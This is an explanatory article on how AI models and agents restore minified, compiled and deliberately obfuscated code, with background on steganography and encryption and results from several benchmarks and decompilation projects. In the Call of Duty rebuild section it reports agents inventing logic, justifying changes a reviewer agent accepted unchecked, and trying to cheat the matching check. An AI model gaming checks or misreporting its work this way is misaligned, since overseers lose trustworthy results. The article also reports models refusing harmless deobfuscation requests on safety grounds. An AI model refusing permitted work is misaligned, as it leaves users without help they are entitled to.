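# How well AI models read obfuscated code, hidden messages and ciphertext, and what can still be hidden from them

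## Three ways of hiding information and what undoes each

People hide information in three broad ways. They make it tedious to read, conceal its existence, or encrypt it with a key. Concealment and encryption go back to antiquity, and programmers have written deliberately unreadable code since the early days of programming. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now read code and text quickly and cheaply. How much this threatens a secret depends on how it was hidden.

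Most code that is tedious to read got that way through routine processing. Browsers receive a web page's JavaScript as text, so developers first minify it, using a tool that shortens names and removes spaces and comments. They do this to make the page load faster, not to keep the code secret. For languages such as C, a compiler turns the source code into instructions for the processor, and vendors often remove the names of functions and variables before they ship the program. The result is called a stripped binary. Reconstructing source code from a compiled program is called decompilation.

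Obfuscation is deliberately rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand, and undoing this is called deobfuscation. *Breaking Abstractions and Unstructuring Data Structures* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1998) gives the example of wrapping a line of the program in the condition "if $7y^2 - 1 \neq x^2$". The condition holds for all whole numbers, because a square leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, while $7y^2 - 1$ leaves 6. The program therefore runs as before, but a reader who doesn't notice that the condition always holds has to keep track of a second path that the program never takes.

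Steganography hides the existence of a message inside something that looks ordinary. *Information Hiding* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1999) collects examples from Herodotus onwards. Histiaeus shaved a slave's head, tattooed a message on it and let the hair grow back. A monk spelled out his lover's name in the first letters of successive chapters of his book, so the book was the cover text and the name was the payload. Watermarking uses similar techniques to put a statistical or invisible mark in a picture, recording or text so that someone can later check where it came from. The mark should survive attempts to remove it, including by an opponent who may have no interest in reading it.

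Encryption turns a message into ciphertext, which is visible but meaningless to anyone without the key. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) describes a cipher as a family of reversible transformations. The key determines which one, $T_i$, is used. The sender applies it to the message $M$ to get the ciphertext $E = T_i M$, and the recipient, with the same key, reverses it by computing $M = T_i^{-1} E$. An eavesdropper may know the whole family and still not know which transformation the sender used.

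### A function before and after minification

Here is a five-line function, with a comment above it, that an online shop might use to work out a delivery charge.

```javascript
// Orders of 50 euros or more ship free.
function shippingCost(orderTotal, weightKg) {
  const freeShippingFrom = 50;
  if (orderTotal >= freeShippingFrom) return 0;
  return Math.ceil(4.95 + 0.8 * weightKg);
}
```

And here is the same function after minification.

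```javascript
function s(t,k){return t>=50?0:Math.ceil(4.95+.8*k)}
```

What the minifier removed:

- the four names, and with them any mention of orders, kilograms or shipping
- the comment, which was the only place that mentioned euros
- the line breaks and most of the spaces

What survived:

- the structure: one test, with zero on one side and a formula on the other
- the constants 50, 4.95 and 0.8
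- the call to `Math.ceil`, JavaScript's built-in function for rounding up, which the minifier can't rename because it lives outside the code

Alderson, a software engineer who works on web performance, makes the general point: a minifier can strip the names but not the logic.

Anyone who has used a few online shops will probably guess that this is a delivery charge. The function alone isn't enough to confirm the guess, but the surrounding code often is, because minification has to preserve the words that customers see on the screen. Nobody can recover the original names with certainty, so someone who "restores" `weightKg` is writing a new name that fits. Collberg and colleagues call this kind of transformation one-way because it removes information from the program.

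### Protection by effort and protection by a key

The browser has to run the minified function, so the file contains everything that determines what the function does. The function is protected only by effort, because a reader may give up before working it out. Obfuscation protects in the same way but demands more effort. Collberg and colleagues offered it as a cheap way to make reverse engineering (working out how a program works from the shipped copy) uneconomic, and said that it could never protect a program completely. Encryption protects by a key, which is a piece of information the reader does not have.

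In 1883, the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the rule, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else counts as public knowledge. One reason is that any secret may get out, so it is best to have few secrets and make them easy to replace, and a key is much easier to replace than a cipher.

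Shannon's definition explains why obfuscated code fails Kerckhoffs's test. He wrote that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the intended recipient and the eavesdropper know the same things. With obfuscated code, the recipient is the customer's computer and the eavesdropper is a curious customer, and both have the same file. Encrypting the program doesn't help much if the key ships with it. Collberg and colleagues pointed out that when a program decrypts itself in software, someone can always intercept the decrypted code; decryption and execution would both have to happen entirely inside the hardware to prevent that.

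Effort can still break some ciphers without the key, though. The cipher used in newspaper puzzles replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! keys, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, too many to try one by one. But Shannon estimated that 50 letters of ciphertext usually leave only one likely English message, and people can find it with a pencil because a partly right key gives partly right text. Once they have T and E right, for example, parts of THE start to appear. Designers of modern ciphers try to remove that feedback. A key with one wrong binary digit out of 128 produces gibberish, so skill at reading doesn't help. An attacker has to search through $2^{128}$ possible keys, unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher or gets hold of the key.

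The computer scientist Ed Felten made a related point in a 2008 comment on an essay from CERIAS, an information security research centre. He wrote that one reason to keep keys secret rather than algorithms is that one can calculate the odds of an adversary guessing a random key. There is no such calculation for the odds that an adversary will give up on reading obfuscated code. The essay was less critical of obscurity than Kerckhoffs was. It argued that obscurity works in many cases, but that it is a mistake to make it the primary protection.

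Steganography can rely on the effort needed to find the message or on a secret key. Anyone who thinks to read the initials can find the monk's acrostic. In a keyed scheme, a shared secret controls how the sender hides the payload, and Petitcolas and colleagues require that an opponent who knows the method but lacks the key have no reason even to suspect a hidden message. Beneš and Böhme (2024) note in *Kerckhoffs in Prison* that Kerckhoffs's principle must be amended for steganography to keep the unaltered cover secret as well as the key, because an opponent who had the original could compare the two versions.

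### Four goals that people confuse

A claim that an AI model "cracked" something can mean that the model explained what the thing does, restored a readable version, extracted a particular secret, or noticed that something was hidden. A model can do any one of these and fail at the others.

*Protecting Software through Obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues, 2016) lists similar aims for people who analyse software. Its running example is a program that contains an encryption routine and a secret key. An analyst may want only the key, or may want the routine, which can be copied into another program without being understood. People have broken copy protection on digital media this way. The hardest aim on the list is to understand the program fully. Similarly, a plain search for numbers in the shipping function finds the threshold of 50 but doesn't show what it is for.

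A model can also work out what a program does without reading the code closely. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) opens with a Java program that computes a binomial coefficient, in this case the number of ways to choose two things out of three. The method was named `binomialCoefficient`, and the model recalled the textbook formula from the name and used it to calculate the answer. That answer is poor evidence of what the model would do without the name. Misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested a small 2025 reasoning model, which correctly predicted programs' output about 64% of the time with either the original names or meaningless ones, and 52% of the time with misleading ones.

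A decompiler typically produces code that works but is full of names like `local_48`, which shows where a value is stored in memory but not what it means. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) reports that models asked to make such code more readable can introduce subtle errors. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) reports that models sometimes invent functions or data structures that were never in the program. *SoK* (2026), a review of source-code recovery with language models, found 53 different metrics for success across about twenty papers, so a claim that code was "recovered" means very little unless the metric is given.

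Noticing hidden information is also different from reading it. Ciphertext, for example, is usually easier to notice than to read. In *Modeling the security of steganographic systems*, Zöllner, Federrath and colleagues divide an attack on steganography into two stages, detecting that someone has used it and then reading the message. They count a system as insecure once an attacker can detect its use. Petitcolas and colleagues retell a story from the First World War in which a censor, suspicious of a cablegram that read "Father is dead", changed it to "Father is deceased" and sent it on. The recipient replied, "Is Father dead or deceased?" The censor now knew there was a code but still had no idea what it meant.

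### Why language models suit this work

A language model has learned from a vast amount of code and text which things usually appear together. A person uses the same kind of knowledge to recognize a delivery charge in `4.95+.8*k`, but the model has it for far more kinds of program than any one person. This also explains why models invent details, since a model that is good at producing likely code will still do so when it has too little evidence to work out the original.

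Models also speed up tedious work. Alderson reckons that going through an enormous JavaScript bundle used to take weeks and now takes minutes. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a model that Anthropic released to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. They distinguish defences that mostly create friction from those that put up a hard barrier, and expect friction to be considerably less effective against attackers who use a model to work through the tedious steps. One of their hard barriers is loading the core of an operating system at a random place in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where anything is. That random location is close to being a key. The model did get past this barrier in at least one case, with the help of a separate flaw. Keys often fail in a similar way, when the secret gets out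 by another route even though the encryption hasn't been broken.

The largest change comes from agents, which are language models that can run tools, see the results and try again. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes agents that pass a compiled program to an ordinary decompiler and work from its output. More importantly, agents can check their own conclusions. Those that Carlini and colleagues used read the code, formed a hypothesis about it, and ran the program to test it. For stripped binaries, the team had the model reconstruct plausible source code first, and then told it to check its findings against the original binary.

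*The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes a very strict check that Chris Lewis uses when decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, a Nintendo 64 game from 1999. His reconstructed C code must compile to exactly the same machine instructions as the original, in the same order and using the same registers, so code that behaves differently fails. The test doesn't check whether variables have the right names, and there is no equivalent test for confirming that a letter contains no hidden message.

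Making information laborious to read protected it for a long time because skilled analysts were scarce. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the example of an antivirus company that receives hundreds of thousands of malware samples every day and may have time for only a very light analysis of each. A patient analyst with good tools could have defeated much of the obfuscation, but no company had enough such analysts. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that once skilled reading is plentiful, hiding information keeps its value only if it depends on a secret key. That is probably right, but a lot of what people hide doesn't fit neatly into either group, such as software that carries its own keys.

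## Restoring minified and compiled code

Minifiers and compilers discard much of what programmers write but must keep everything the program needs to run. Restoring the code means guessing the missing part from what is left. Language models have become very good at this, but how far anyone can trust the result depends heavily on whether there is an easy way to check it.

### What the tools discard and what they keep

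A compiler discards even more than a minifier. Suppose a program has a record called `parcel`, with three fields for weight, width and height. In the compiled program the record is a stretch of memory, and the instructions refer to the fields by their position in it. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) shows that a decompiler working from a stripped binary turns a record with three fields into three separate variables, so the reader loses the fields' names and can't tell that the fields belong together. Compilers also rearrange code to make it run faster, for example by copying a short function into every place that uses it.

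As with minification, the constants, the logic and any text the program uses survive. A program that relies on shared libraries, such as those of the operating system, has to request their functions by name, so those names usually survive stripping too. These clues are often enough to guess the missing names, a task researchers call name recovery. If a function opens a file, reads it line by line and splits each line at an equals sign, it probably loads settings, and a model that has seen thousands of similar functions will suggest a name like `load_config`.

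A single leftover word can make it unnecessary to read the code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, a set of test programs, some of which contain hidden behaviours for an agent to find. An early version of one program still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text. An agent searched the file for text, found the name and located the trigger without analysing the code. The team removed the name and added an automatic test for similar leaks.

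Name recovery is hard to score because there is no single right answer. Feitelson and others, cited by Won and colleagues, found that two developers independently naming the same function choose the same name only 6.9% of the time. A test that accepts only the original name will mark `compute` as wrong if the programmer wrote `calculate`. Some researchers score this way, while others give credit for similar meanings. They also test on different programs. One naming tool, AsmDepictor, got an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.715 on its developers' data and 0.05 in another team's comparison.

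### Comparing minified programs by their structure

Alderson wanted to know what had changed between two versions of a popular package from npm, the registry JavaScript programmers install shared code from. Attackers had recently slipped malicious code into packages there. The package was many megabytes of minified JavaScript, which is a lot for a model to read at once. Comparing the two files as text wouldn't have helped much, because a minifier reassigns short names each time it runs, and one new function can change the names of many others.

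He had the agent compare syntax trees instead. A syntax tree shows which parts of the code belong inside which others. Browsers build one for every script they run, as a step towards turning it into machine code. Here is the tree for the body of the minified shipping function, `return t>=50?0:Math.ceil(4.95+.8*k)`.

```
return
└─ choice
   ├─ condition: >=
   │  ├─ variable t
   │  └─ number 50
   ├─ if true: number 0
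   └─ if false: call Math.ceil
      └─ +
         ├─ number 4.95
         └─ *
            ├─ number 0.8
            └─ variable k
```

If the variables are renamed `a` and `q` in the next version of the minified file and the shop raises its threshold to 60, the tree keeps the same shape, and only the names and one number change. A comparison that ignores variable names will therefore show only the new threshold.

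Alderson told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build the trees for both versions, find the differences and give the most interesting ones to ten more agents, each of which could read its part of the code closely. He had a combined report in less than ten minutes. It covered feature flags (switches that turn parts of a product on or off), unreleased functions, logging and telemetry, and details of the internal architecture that were not meant to be public.

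He thought the result was almost as good as an analysis of the original source code. That is one person's impression of one package, and he didn't count the errors. The feature flags and telemetry events he was looking for also suited the method. Their names are usually stored as text, which the minifier doesn't change, so the agents may not have needed to recover many names.

Language models did less well in a test on Java programs. Researchers from three Korean universities built 857 valid samples with ProGuard, a tool that shrinks Java programs and replaces the names in them with short, meaningless ones. They asked language models to restore the code, and presented the work at the SANER software engineering conference in March 2026. In about 32% of the results, the program's function or structure had degraded. Prompts that told the model to preserve the program's logic and its calls to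 other code reduced the share of poor results from 30% to 18%.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Alderson wanted to know what was in the package, and a report can be useful even if it gets some details wrong, whereas a restored program has to be right everywhere. The improvement from better prompts suggests that some of the damage came from models changing code they could have left alone, but the remaining 18% is still a lot for anyone who plans to run the result.

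### Reading compiled programs

The strongest models now depend much less on names. Spence and colleagues spent more than 5,000 hours of expert time writing the 19 programs in SRE-Bench, which average about 17,000 lines each. They kept the programs private so that no model could have seen the source in training. An agent's tasks include decoding archives in an unknown file format and reversing the effects of simulated malware, and a program grades the answers.

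For 16 of the programs, the team tried every combination of three compiler settings. Removing the names lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10% to 15%, and did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. Rearranging the code for speed and copying libraries into the program are the main obstacles for human analysts, but they made almost no difference to the four strongest models' scores. On builds that combined all three changes, Fable 5.1 still averaged 5.33 points out of 6. Deliberate protection lowered most models' scores much further. GPT-6 Astra's results are incomplete because the public version refused so often on safety grounds that only 181 of the 262 binaries produced a result to grade.

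The programs had to be private because a model can do very well on a familiar program without analysing much of it. The team showed this with three compression programs, each compiled in eight ways.

| Program | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small private program, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| Public encoder with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
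| Full-size private program | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24 to $31 |

The altered public encoder was about as easy to restore as the tiny program, since most of its source is available online. If a company ships a lightly modified open-source program as a stripped binary, compilation therefore protects the code much less than one would expect from the file's size.

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and scored the models' and people's written explanations on the same seven points. Neither the people nor the models could run the programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, which has freely downloadable weights, were all statistically within one point of the best human analysts on both programs. Replacing the decompiled code with source code made no detectable difference to the frontier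 models, although a small difference would have been easy to miss with five runs per condition.

In the earlier study, done before agents could do the whole job, some participants worked with a language model. The model's help roughly doubled the rate at which novices understood the programs and brought them level with experts, who gained little.

Human analysts follow a program's structure and keep returning to functions to revise earlier ideas, but the strong agents jumped around, fetched a lot of code and rarely looked at any of it twice. Doria and colleagues call this "greedy fetching". It works as long as the code fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The team measured 4,000 real programs and found that the decompiled code was too big for a window of a million tokens (short pieces of text) for 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the group of programs.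 Raw machine instructions took up about twice as much space. For larger programs, agents need to choose what to read and keep notes.

There is less evidence about commercial software. Carlini and colleagues call Claude Mythos Preview "extremely capable" at reconstructing source code from stripped binaries, and say they used it to find vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. But they give no success rate for the reconstruction. They also couldn't describe the vulnerabilities, because as of April 2026 the vendors had not fixed any of them.

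The team describes the reconstructed source as "(plausible)" and, in the prompt, as "best-effort". Plausible source is code that someone could have written to produce a program like this one. It may differ from what the vendor wrote, and it may not behave the same way in every case. These differences matter less for finding vulnerabilities, because a flaw that works against the original binary is real even if the reconstruction is full of mistakes. Someone who wants to rebuild or maintain the program needs a more accurate reconstruction.

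### Matching decompilation

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games have a much stricter standard, the one Chris Lewis uses for *Snowboard Kids 2*. They call it matching decompilation, and they usually do it one function at a time:

1. Read the machine instructions for a function and work out what they do.
2. Write C code that might have produced those instructions.
3. Compile it with the same compiler and settings that the original developers used.
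4. Compare the result with the original, byte for byte.
5. If anything differs, change the C code and try again.

Once every function matches, the hobbyists have source code that compiles into exactly the game that was sold. *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* gives *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* as examples of entire games that volunteers have restored this way. They could spend hours on a single function.

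The comparison suits agents because it shows clearly whether each guess is right, without a person having to check. An agent can be wrong fifty times in a row and lose only time and tokens. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credits this automatic check for much of the sudden progress in autumn 2026, when projects for *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved* all reached major milestones. It also notes that many of these successes build on five or six years of volunteer work. Agents are mostly finishing the last part, where projects used to stall.

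Decompiling a game is harder when the project starts from nothing. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes an attempt to decompile *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually large functions. An automated process built around a language model had matched 74% of the functions in a benchmark. The *Klonoa* project decompiled 51% of the game and found a hidden feature that nobody had found in 25 years.

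In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis describes mistakes agents made in his own work more than a year ago. The agents miscalculated the positions of fields in a record, forgot the rules of the 1989 version of C, and had trouble reproducing the exact control flow of complicated functions. These mistakes are annoying but fairly harmless, because the compiler or the comparison catches them immediately.

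Matching code can still be unreadable. Willison quotes Lewis as saying that a good match should also look like something a developer of the period would plausibly have written. That takes judgement, and there is no automatic test for it.

### A game rebuilt without a check, and then with one

In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, the developer Maurice Heumann (2026) describes three months of using agents to decompile an unnamed first-person shooter. He started without the check and found out how much it matters. At first, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. After a month they had worked through about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable.

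The agents also made up some of the logic, removed other parts they considered unnecessary, and got data types and the layout of records wrong. The original game read its settings directly from memory, but the agents replaced this with a table lookup that was orders of magnitude slower.

The reviewing agent had approved much of this. When the agents writing the code left comments justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept them without checking the change against the original game. Heumann attributes this to never having defined what counted as correct. The agents were also supposed to modernise the game, so a departure from the original could look like an improvement. He postponed the modernisation and added an automatic check that passed or failed each function.

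Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the game is *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and that the rebuilt code now includes 99% of the game's functions, with 83% matching the original byte for byte. Heumann says the game is fully playable and puts the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions. The agents tried to cheat the check at first, so it had to be hard to fool as well as cheap to run.

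Heumann was also changing his instructions and his mix of models, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, the first month is good evidence that capable agents can produce a reconstruction that is badly wrong but convincing, because the game loads its maps or the code is tidy. The 16% of functions that are present but don't match are harder to judge than the rest. Different instructions can do the same thing, so these functions may behave exactly like the originals, but the comparison can't confirm it.

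### Why decomp.dev closed

On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked decompilation projects for dozens of classic games, announced that it was partly closing. Each game had a percentage that rose towards 100 as volunteers matched more of its functions (GamesRadar+, *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*). According to Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, the site has taken down its public index and accepts no new projects, but existing projects keep their own pages and history.

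Luke Street, who runs the site under the name "encounter", objects to how people use AI, not to AI itself. He wrote that "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews" it can speed up decompilation significantly. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes him saying that recent models are much better at following complex directions and at writing natural code.

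The projects are open source, so anyone can fork one, meaning copy it and develop it separately. Street said people were forking unfinished projects and "finishing" them with AI while contributing little or nothing to the originals. He called these hostile forks. Some of the original teams avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons. Others use it themselves but don't want contributions from people who have made no effort to check the code's quality, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026).

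He also complained about people racing to release poor ports (versions of a game for another system, such as the PC). Some use static recompilation, which translates the original machine code into a form that runs on a modern computer without first producing readable source. The person who releases such a port may have no idea how the game works and can't easily add to it. Calling the port a "decomp" hides how it differs from a decompiled game. Street said the main purpose of decompilation had always been research into how the games were made. One hobbyist couldn't keep policing all this across hundreds of projects.

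The automatic check helps to explain why the problem became so bad. Street had added the percentages to keep volunteers motivated, and for years they worked because a match was very hard to get. A person who matched a difficult function had usually learned something about the game. But the check only compared bytes, and agents could now produce a match without anyone learning anything. Street called the result a "hollow numbers game", played partly by people who wanted to use up tokens and watch the number go up.

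### Where there is no cheap check

For restoring code, an automatic check that is easy to run probably matters as much as skill at reading. Heumann's agents could read machine code well enough to write a readable version of most of the game in a month, but he needed the check to find out which parts were right. So a striking success at matching an old game is weak evidence about how agents would do on tasks where they have no way to detect their mistakes.

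Restored names and comments can't be checked by recompiling the code and comparing the result with the original binary. That comparison also requires the original compiler and settings, which aren't always available. Hobbyists can often obtain them for an old console, but an analyst looking at an unfamiliar commercial program may not know which compiler the vendor used. Running the program and the reconstruction side by side is a useful substitute, but it only covers the inputs that someone thinks to try.

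The same problem affects the search for vulnerabilities. When Carlini and colleagues looked for errors in how programs handle memory, they could use a tool that detects the error as it happens, and they had not yet seen a false alarm. They had no equally reliable test for logic errors, such as a login function that lets the wrong person in, because the program does nothing obviously forbidden and the error can only be recognized by knowing what the program was supposed to do.

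In SRE-Bench tests without safeguards or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra fully solved a binary on 88.0% of attempts. Given four attempts at each binary, it solved 99.2% of them at least once. But the benchmark's private grader identified the successful attempts, and for 69 of the 262 binaries the four attempts included both successes and failures. Spence and colleagues didn't test whether an agent could tell the successes from the failures. An analyst with a new piece of malware has no grader, and could easily end up with four confidently worded reports that disagree.

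## Deliberately obfuscated programs

Obfuscators make code hard to read on purpose, whereas minifiers and compilers do so as a side effect. Obfuscators can also go much further because they are free to make the program longer and slower. Software companies use them to protect their products, and malware authors use them to delay analysis. Agents can now get secrets out of many obfuscated programs, but often without undoing the obfuscation, so it is hard to say whether they have defeated it.

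### Five standard transformations

Most obfuscators combine a handful of standard transformations. The shipping function, `return t>=50?0:Math.ceil(4.95+.8*k)`, is small enough to show how they work.

The mildest form of obfuscation is to encode the constants. The number 50 can reveal a lot about what a program does, so an obfuscator might replace it with `90^104`. The `^` stands for XOR, which compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. In binary, 90 is 1011010 and 104 is 1101000, so the result is 0110010, or 50. Searching the file for 50 no longer finds it, but anyone who evaluates the expression can recover it. Obfuscators similarly store text in scrambled form and rebuild it when the program needs it.

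Mixed Boolean arithmetic replaces ordinary sums with a mixture of arithmetic and operations on binary digits. One of the rules it uses is

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2(x \wedge y)$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR and $\wedge$ is AND, which writes a 1 only where both numbers have one. Take $x = 5$ and $y = 3$, which are 101 and 011 in binary. XOR gives 110, or 6, and AND gives 001, or 1. The right-hand side is therefore $6 + 2 \times 1 = 8$, as it should be. The rule works for the same reason as adding in columns on paper. XOR adds each column and ignores the carries, AND finds the columns that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one column to the left. Since the right-hand side has a plus sign of its own, an obfuscator can apply the rule again and again until a single addition fills a page.

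Flattening hides the order in which a function's steps run. The obfuscator cuts it into blocks, puts them side by side in a loop, and uses a number to choose which block runs next.

```javascript
function s(t,k){
  let n=2, r;
  while(n!==0){
    switch(n){
      case 1: r=Math.ceil(4.95+.8*k); n=0; break;
      case 2: n=t>=50?3:1; break;
      case 3: r=0; n=0; break;
    }
  }
  return r;
}
```

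For a 30-euro order that weighs 2 kg, `n` starts at 2, changes to 1 because 30 is less than 50, and changes to 0 after the function calculates a charge of 7 euros. Three blocks are easy to follow, but a long function may have hundreds. The obfuscator can also add blocks that never run, guarded by conditions like the one Collberg and colleagues described.

Virtualization replaces the function's machine instructions with instructions for a processor that the obfuscator invents. The obfuscator ships these with an interpreter that carries them out one at a time. The interpreter's dispatcher fetches each instruction and passes it to the right handler, which might add two numbers or compare them. A decompiler shows only the interpreter, which looks much the same whatever the function does. To find out what the function does, a reader has to understand the handlers and then use them to translate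 the new instructions, which are stored as a long list of numbers.

*Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) is one of several works that rank virtualization among the most powerful forms of obfuscation. It also notes that virtualized programs are often too long for a language model to take in. A small model trained for the paper labeled 99.8% of the interpreter's parts correctly. These labels help an analyst find the handlers, but they don't explain what the function does.

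The last of the five transformations creates a function's code only when the program runs. The file holds an encrypted, intermediate version of the function. The running program turns this into machine instructions in memory and jumps to them. Those instructions aren't in the file, so someone has to run the program to see them.

### Models without tools

The first large tests asked models to clean up obfuscated code. In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) took 1,298 JavaScript solutions to programming problems and applied seven transformations, alone and in combination, to make 36,260 obfuscated programs. Every problem came with test cases, so the team could check whether each cleaned-up program still gave the right answers.

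GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, produced a working program 93% of the time, and the weakest did so 30% of the time. Two conventional tools that follow hand-written rules each succeeded about 84% of the time. But a tool could pass this test by returning the program unchanged, so the team also measured how much simpler the code became. One of the conventional tools shortened it by only 2% on average, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Scrambled text was the hardest transformation for the models. GPT-4o did unexpectedly badly on code that had only lost its spaces and comments, because its safety filter refused some requests.

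*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes BinDeObfBench, a similar benchmark for compiled programs. Its roughly 2.1 million obfuscated programs come from applying six transformations to 2,092 C and C++ programs, in all 63 possible combinations, and compiling the results for four kinds of processor at four levels of optimization. The models saw a decompiler's output and had to simplify it. The models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were already old when the benchmark came out in April 2026.

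Decompiled code usually can't run, so the team had no test cases. They scored each result from 0 to 100 for how closely its meaning matched the decompiled original. Part of the score came from another language model, and part came from checking for the same inputs, function calls and return values. On code obfuscated with one transformation, a small model the team had trained for this task scored 78.2. On code obfuscated with all six, it scored 58.3, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, scored 62.9.

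These scores overstate how well the models did, because the obfuscated code already scores well before a model changes it. DeepSeek-R1 raised the score of flattened functions only from 68.2 to 72.2, and it lowered the score of functions with conditions that are always true from 70.0 to 63.1. It was much better at simplifying code, and cut a standard estimate of the effort needed to read code with mixed Boolean arithmetic by about 80%.

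D810, a conventional tool with rules for undoing flattening, recovered the text of flattened functions far more closely than DeepSeek-R1 did, scoring 83 against 46, but it couldn't handle combinations of obfuscation techniques. An agent can run a tool like D810 and then work on whatever is left, so these results probably understate what the same models could have done with tools.

### Where people and models get stuck

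Le and colleagues compared small models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. Each task was to predict what a function of fewer than 15 lines would return for a given input. There were 20 functions, each in five versions.

| Version of the function | Students correct | Best small model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% |
| Meaningless names | 39% | 64% |
| Misleading names | 38% | 52% |
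| Flattened | 34% | 57% |
| Flattened, with meaningless names | 31% | 56% |

The students and the four models that reason step by step tended to fail on the same tasks. The correlation between the students' results and those of each reasoning model was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both. For the other three models, it was close to zero. Flattening hurt the models more when it produced more blocks to track, although this correlation was weak.

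Unlike the others, the students who described themselves as experts did better on functions with misleading names (56% right) than on the originals (40%). Le and colleagues suggest that experts pay less attention to names and more to structure. They found no model that showed the same pattern. The group was small, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the human participants were undergraduates rather than professional analysts. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes obfuscated code hard to read than about who reads it best. People and small models have difficulty tracking a flattened function's state just by reading the code, but an agent can avoid the problem by running the function.

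### Opus 4.6 against Tigress

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an experiment from April 2026 with a stronger model and better tools. The researchers wrote a small program that checks a password. It stores only a scrambled version of the correct password and a number from which it calculates four keys. To get the password, an agent has to work out how the program scrambles it and reverse the process.

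The researchers compiled the program once without obfuscation and 21 times with different settings of Tigress, a powerful academic obfuscator. They gave each of the 22 versions to a fresh copy of Claude Opus 4.6 that could use a professional decompiler. The agents could write and run scripts, but they had to find the password without running the program. Another copy of the model supervised them and stopped any that were repeating themselves without making progress.

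Two runs hung. Of the other 20 targets, the agents solved eight, one of which was the version without obfuscation.

| Transformations | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | solved | $0.43 | 1 min 55 s |
| Mixed Boolean arithmetic | solved | $0.47 | 2 min 20 s |
| Flattening | solved | $1.27 | 6 min 56 s |
| Encoded constants | solved | $1.65 | 9 min 38 s |
| Virtualization | solved | $6.00 | 25 min 28 s |
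| Code generated at run time | failed | $5.90 | 32 min 18 s |
| Code generated at run time, second type | stopped | $6 or more | |
| Encoded constants and mixed Boolean arithmetic | solved | $1.08 | 6 min 13 s |
| Flattening and mixed Boolean arithmetic | solved | $1.47 | 8 min 3 s |
| Virtualization and mixed Boolean arithmetic | solved | $3.85 | 19 min 5 s |
| Virtualization and encoded constants | stopped | $5 or more | |
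| Flattening and virtualization | stopped | $3 or more | |
| Code generated at run time and mixed Boolean arithmetic | stopped | $3 or more | |
| Seven heavier combinations | none solved | from about $2 to $6 or more | |

Elastic puts the average cost of a success at $2.39, but the eight successes in its table average $2.03. The individual figures are rough too, because each target had only one run. Virtualization alone cost more than virtualization with mixed Boolean arithmetic added, which is hard to explain except by chance.

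The researchers then rebuilt six of the obfuscated targets that Opus 4.6 had solved, this time with Tigress's most aggressive settings. The model solved all six again. The cost rose by half or less for most of them and fell slightly for virtualization. The exception was flattening with mixed Boolean arithmetic, where the cost rose from $1.47 to $6.60 and the time from 8 minutes to 35. Elastic's explanation is that this combination makes a function enormous, whereas the handlers in Tigress's virtual processors stay small and easy to read even at the highest settings.

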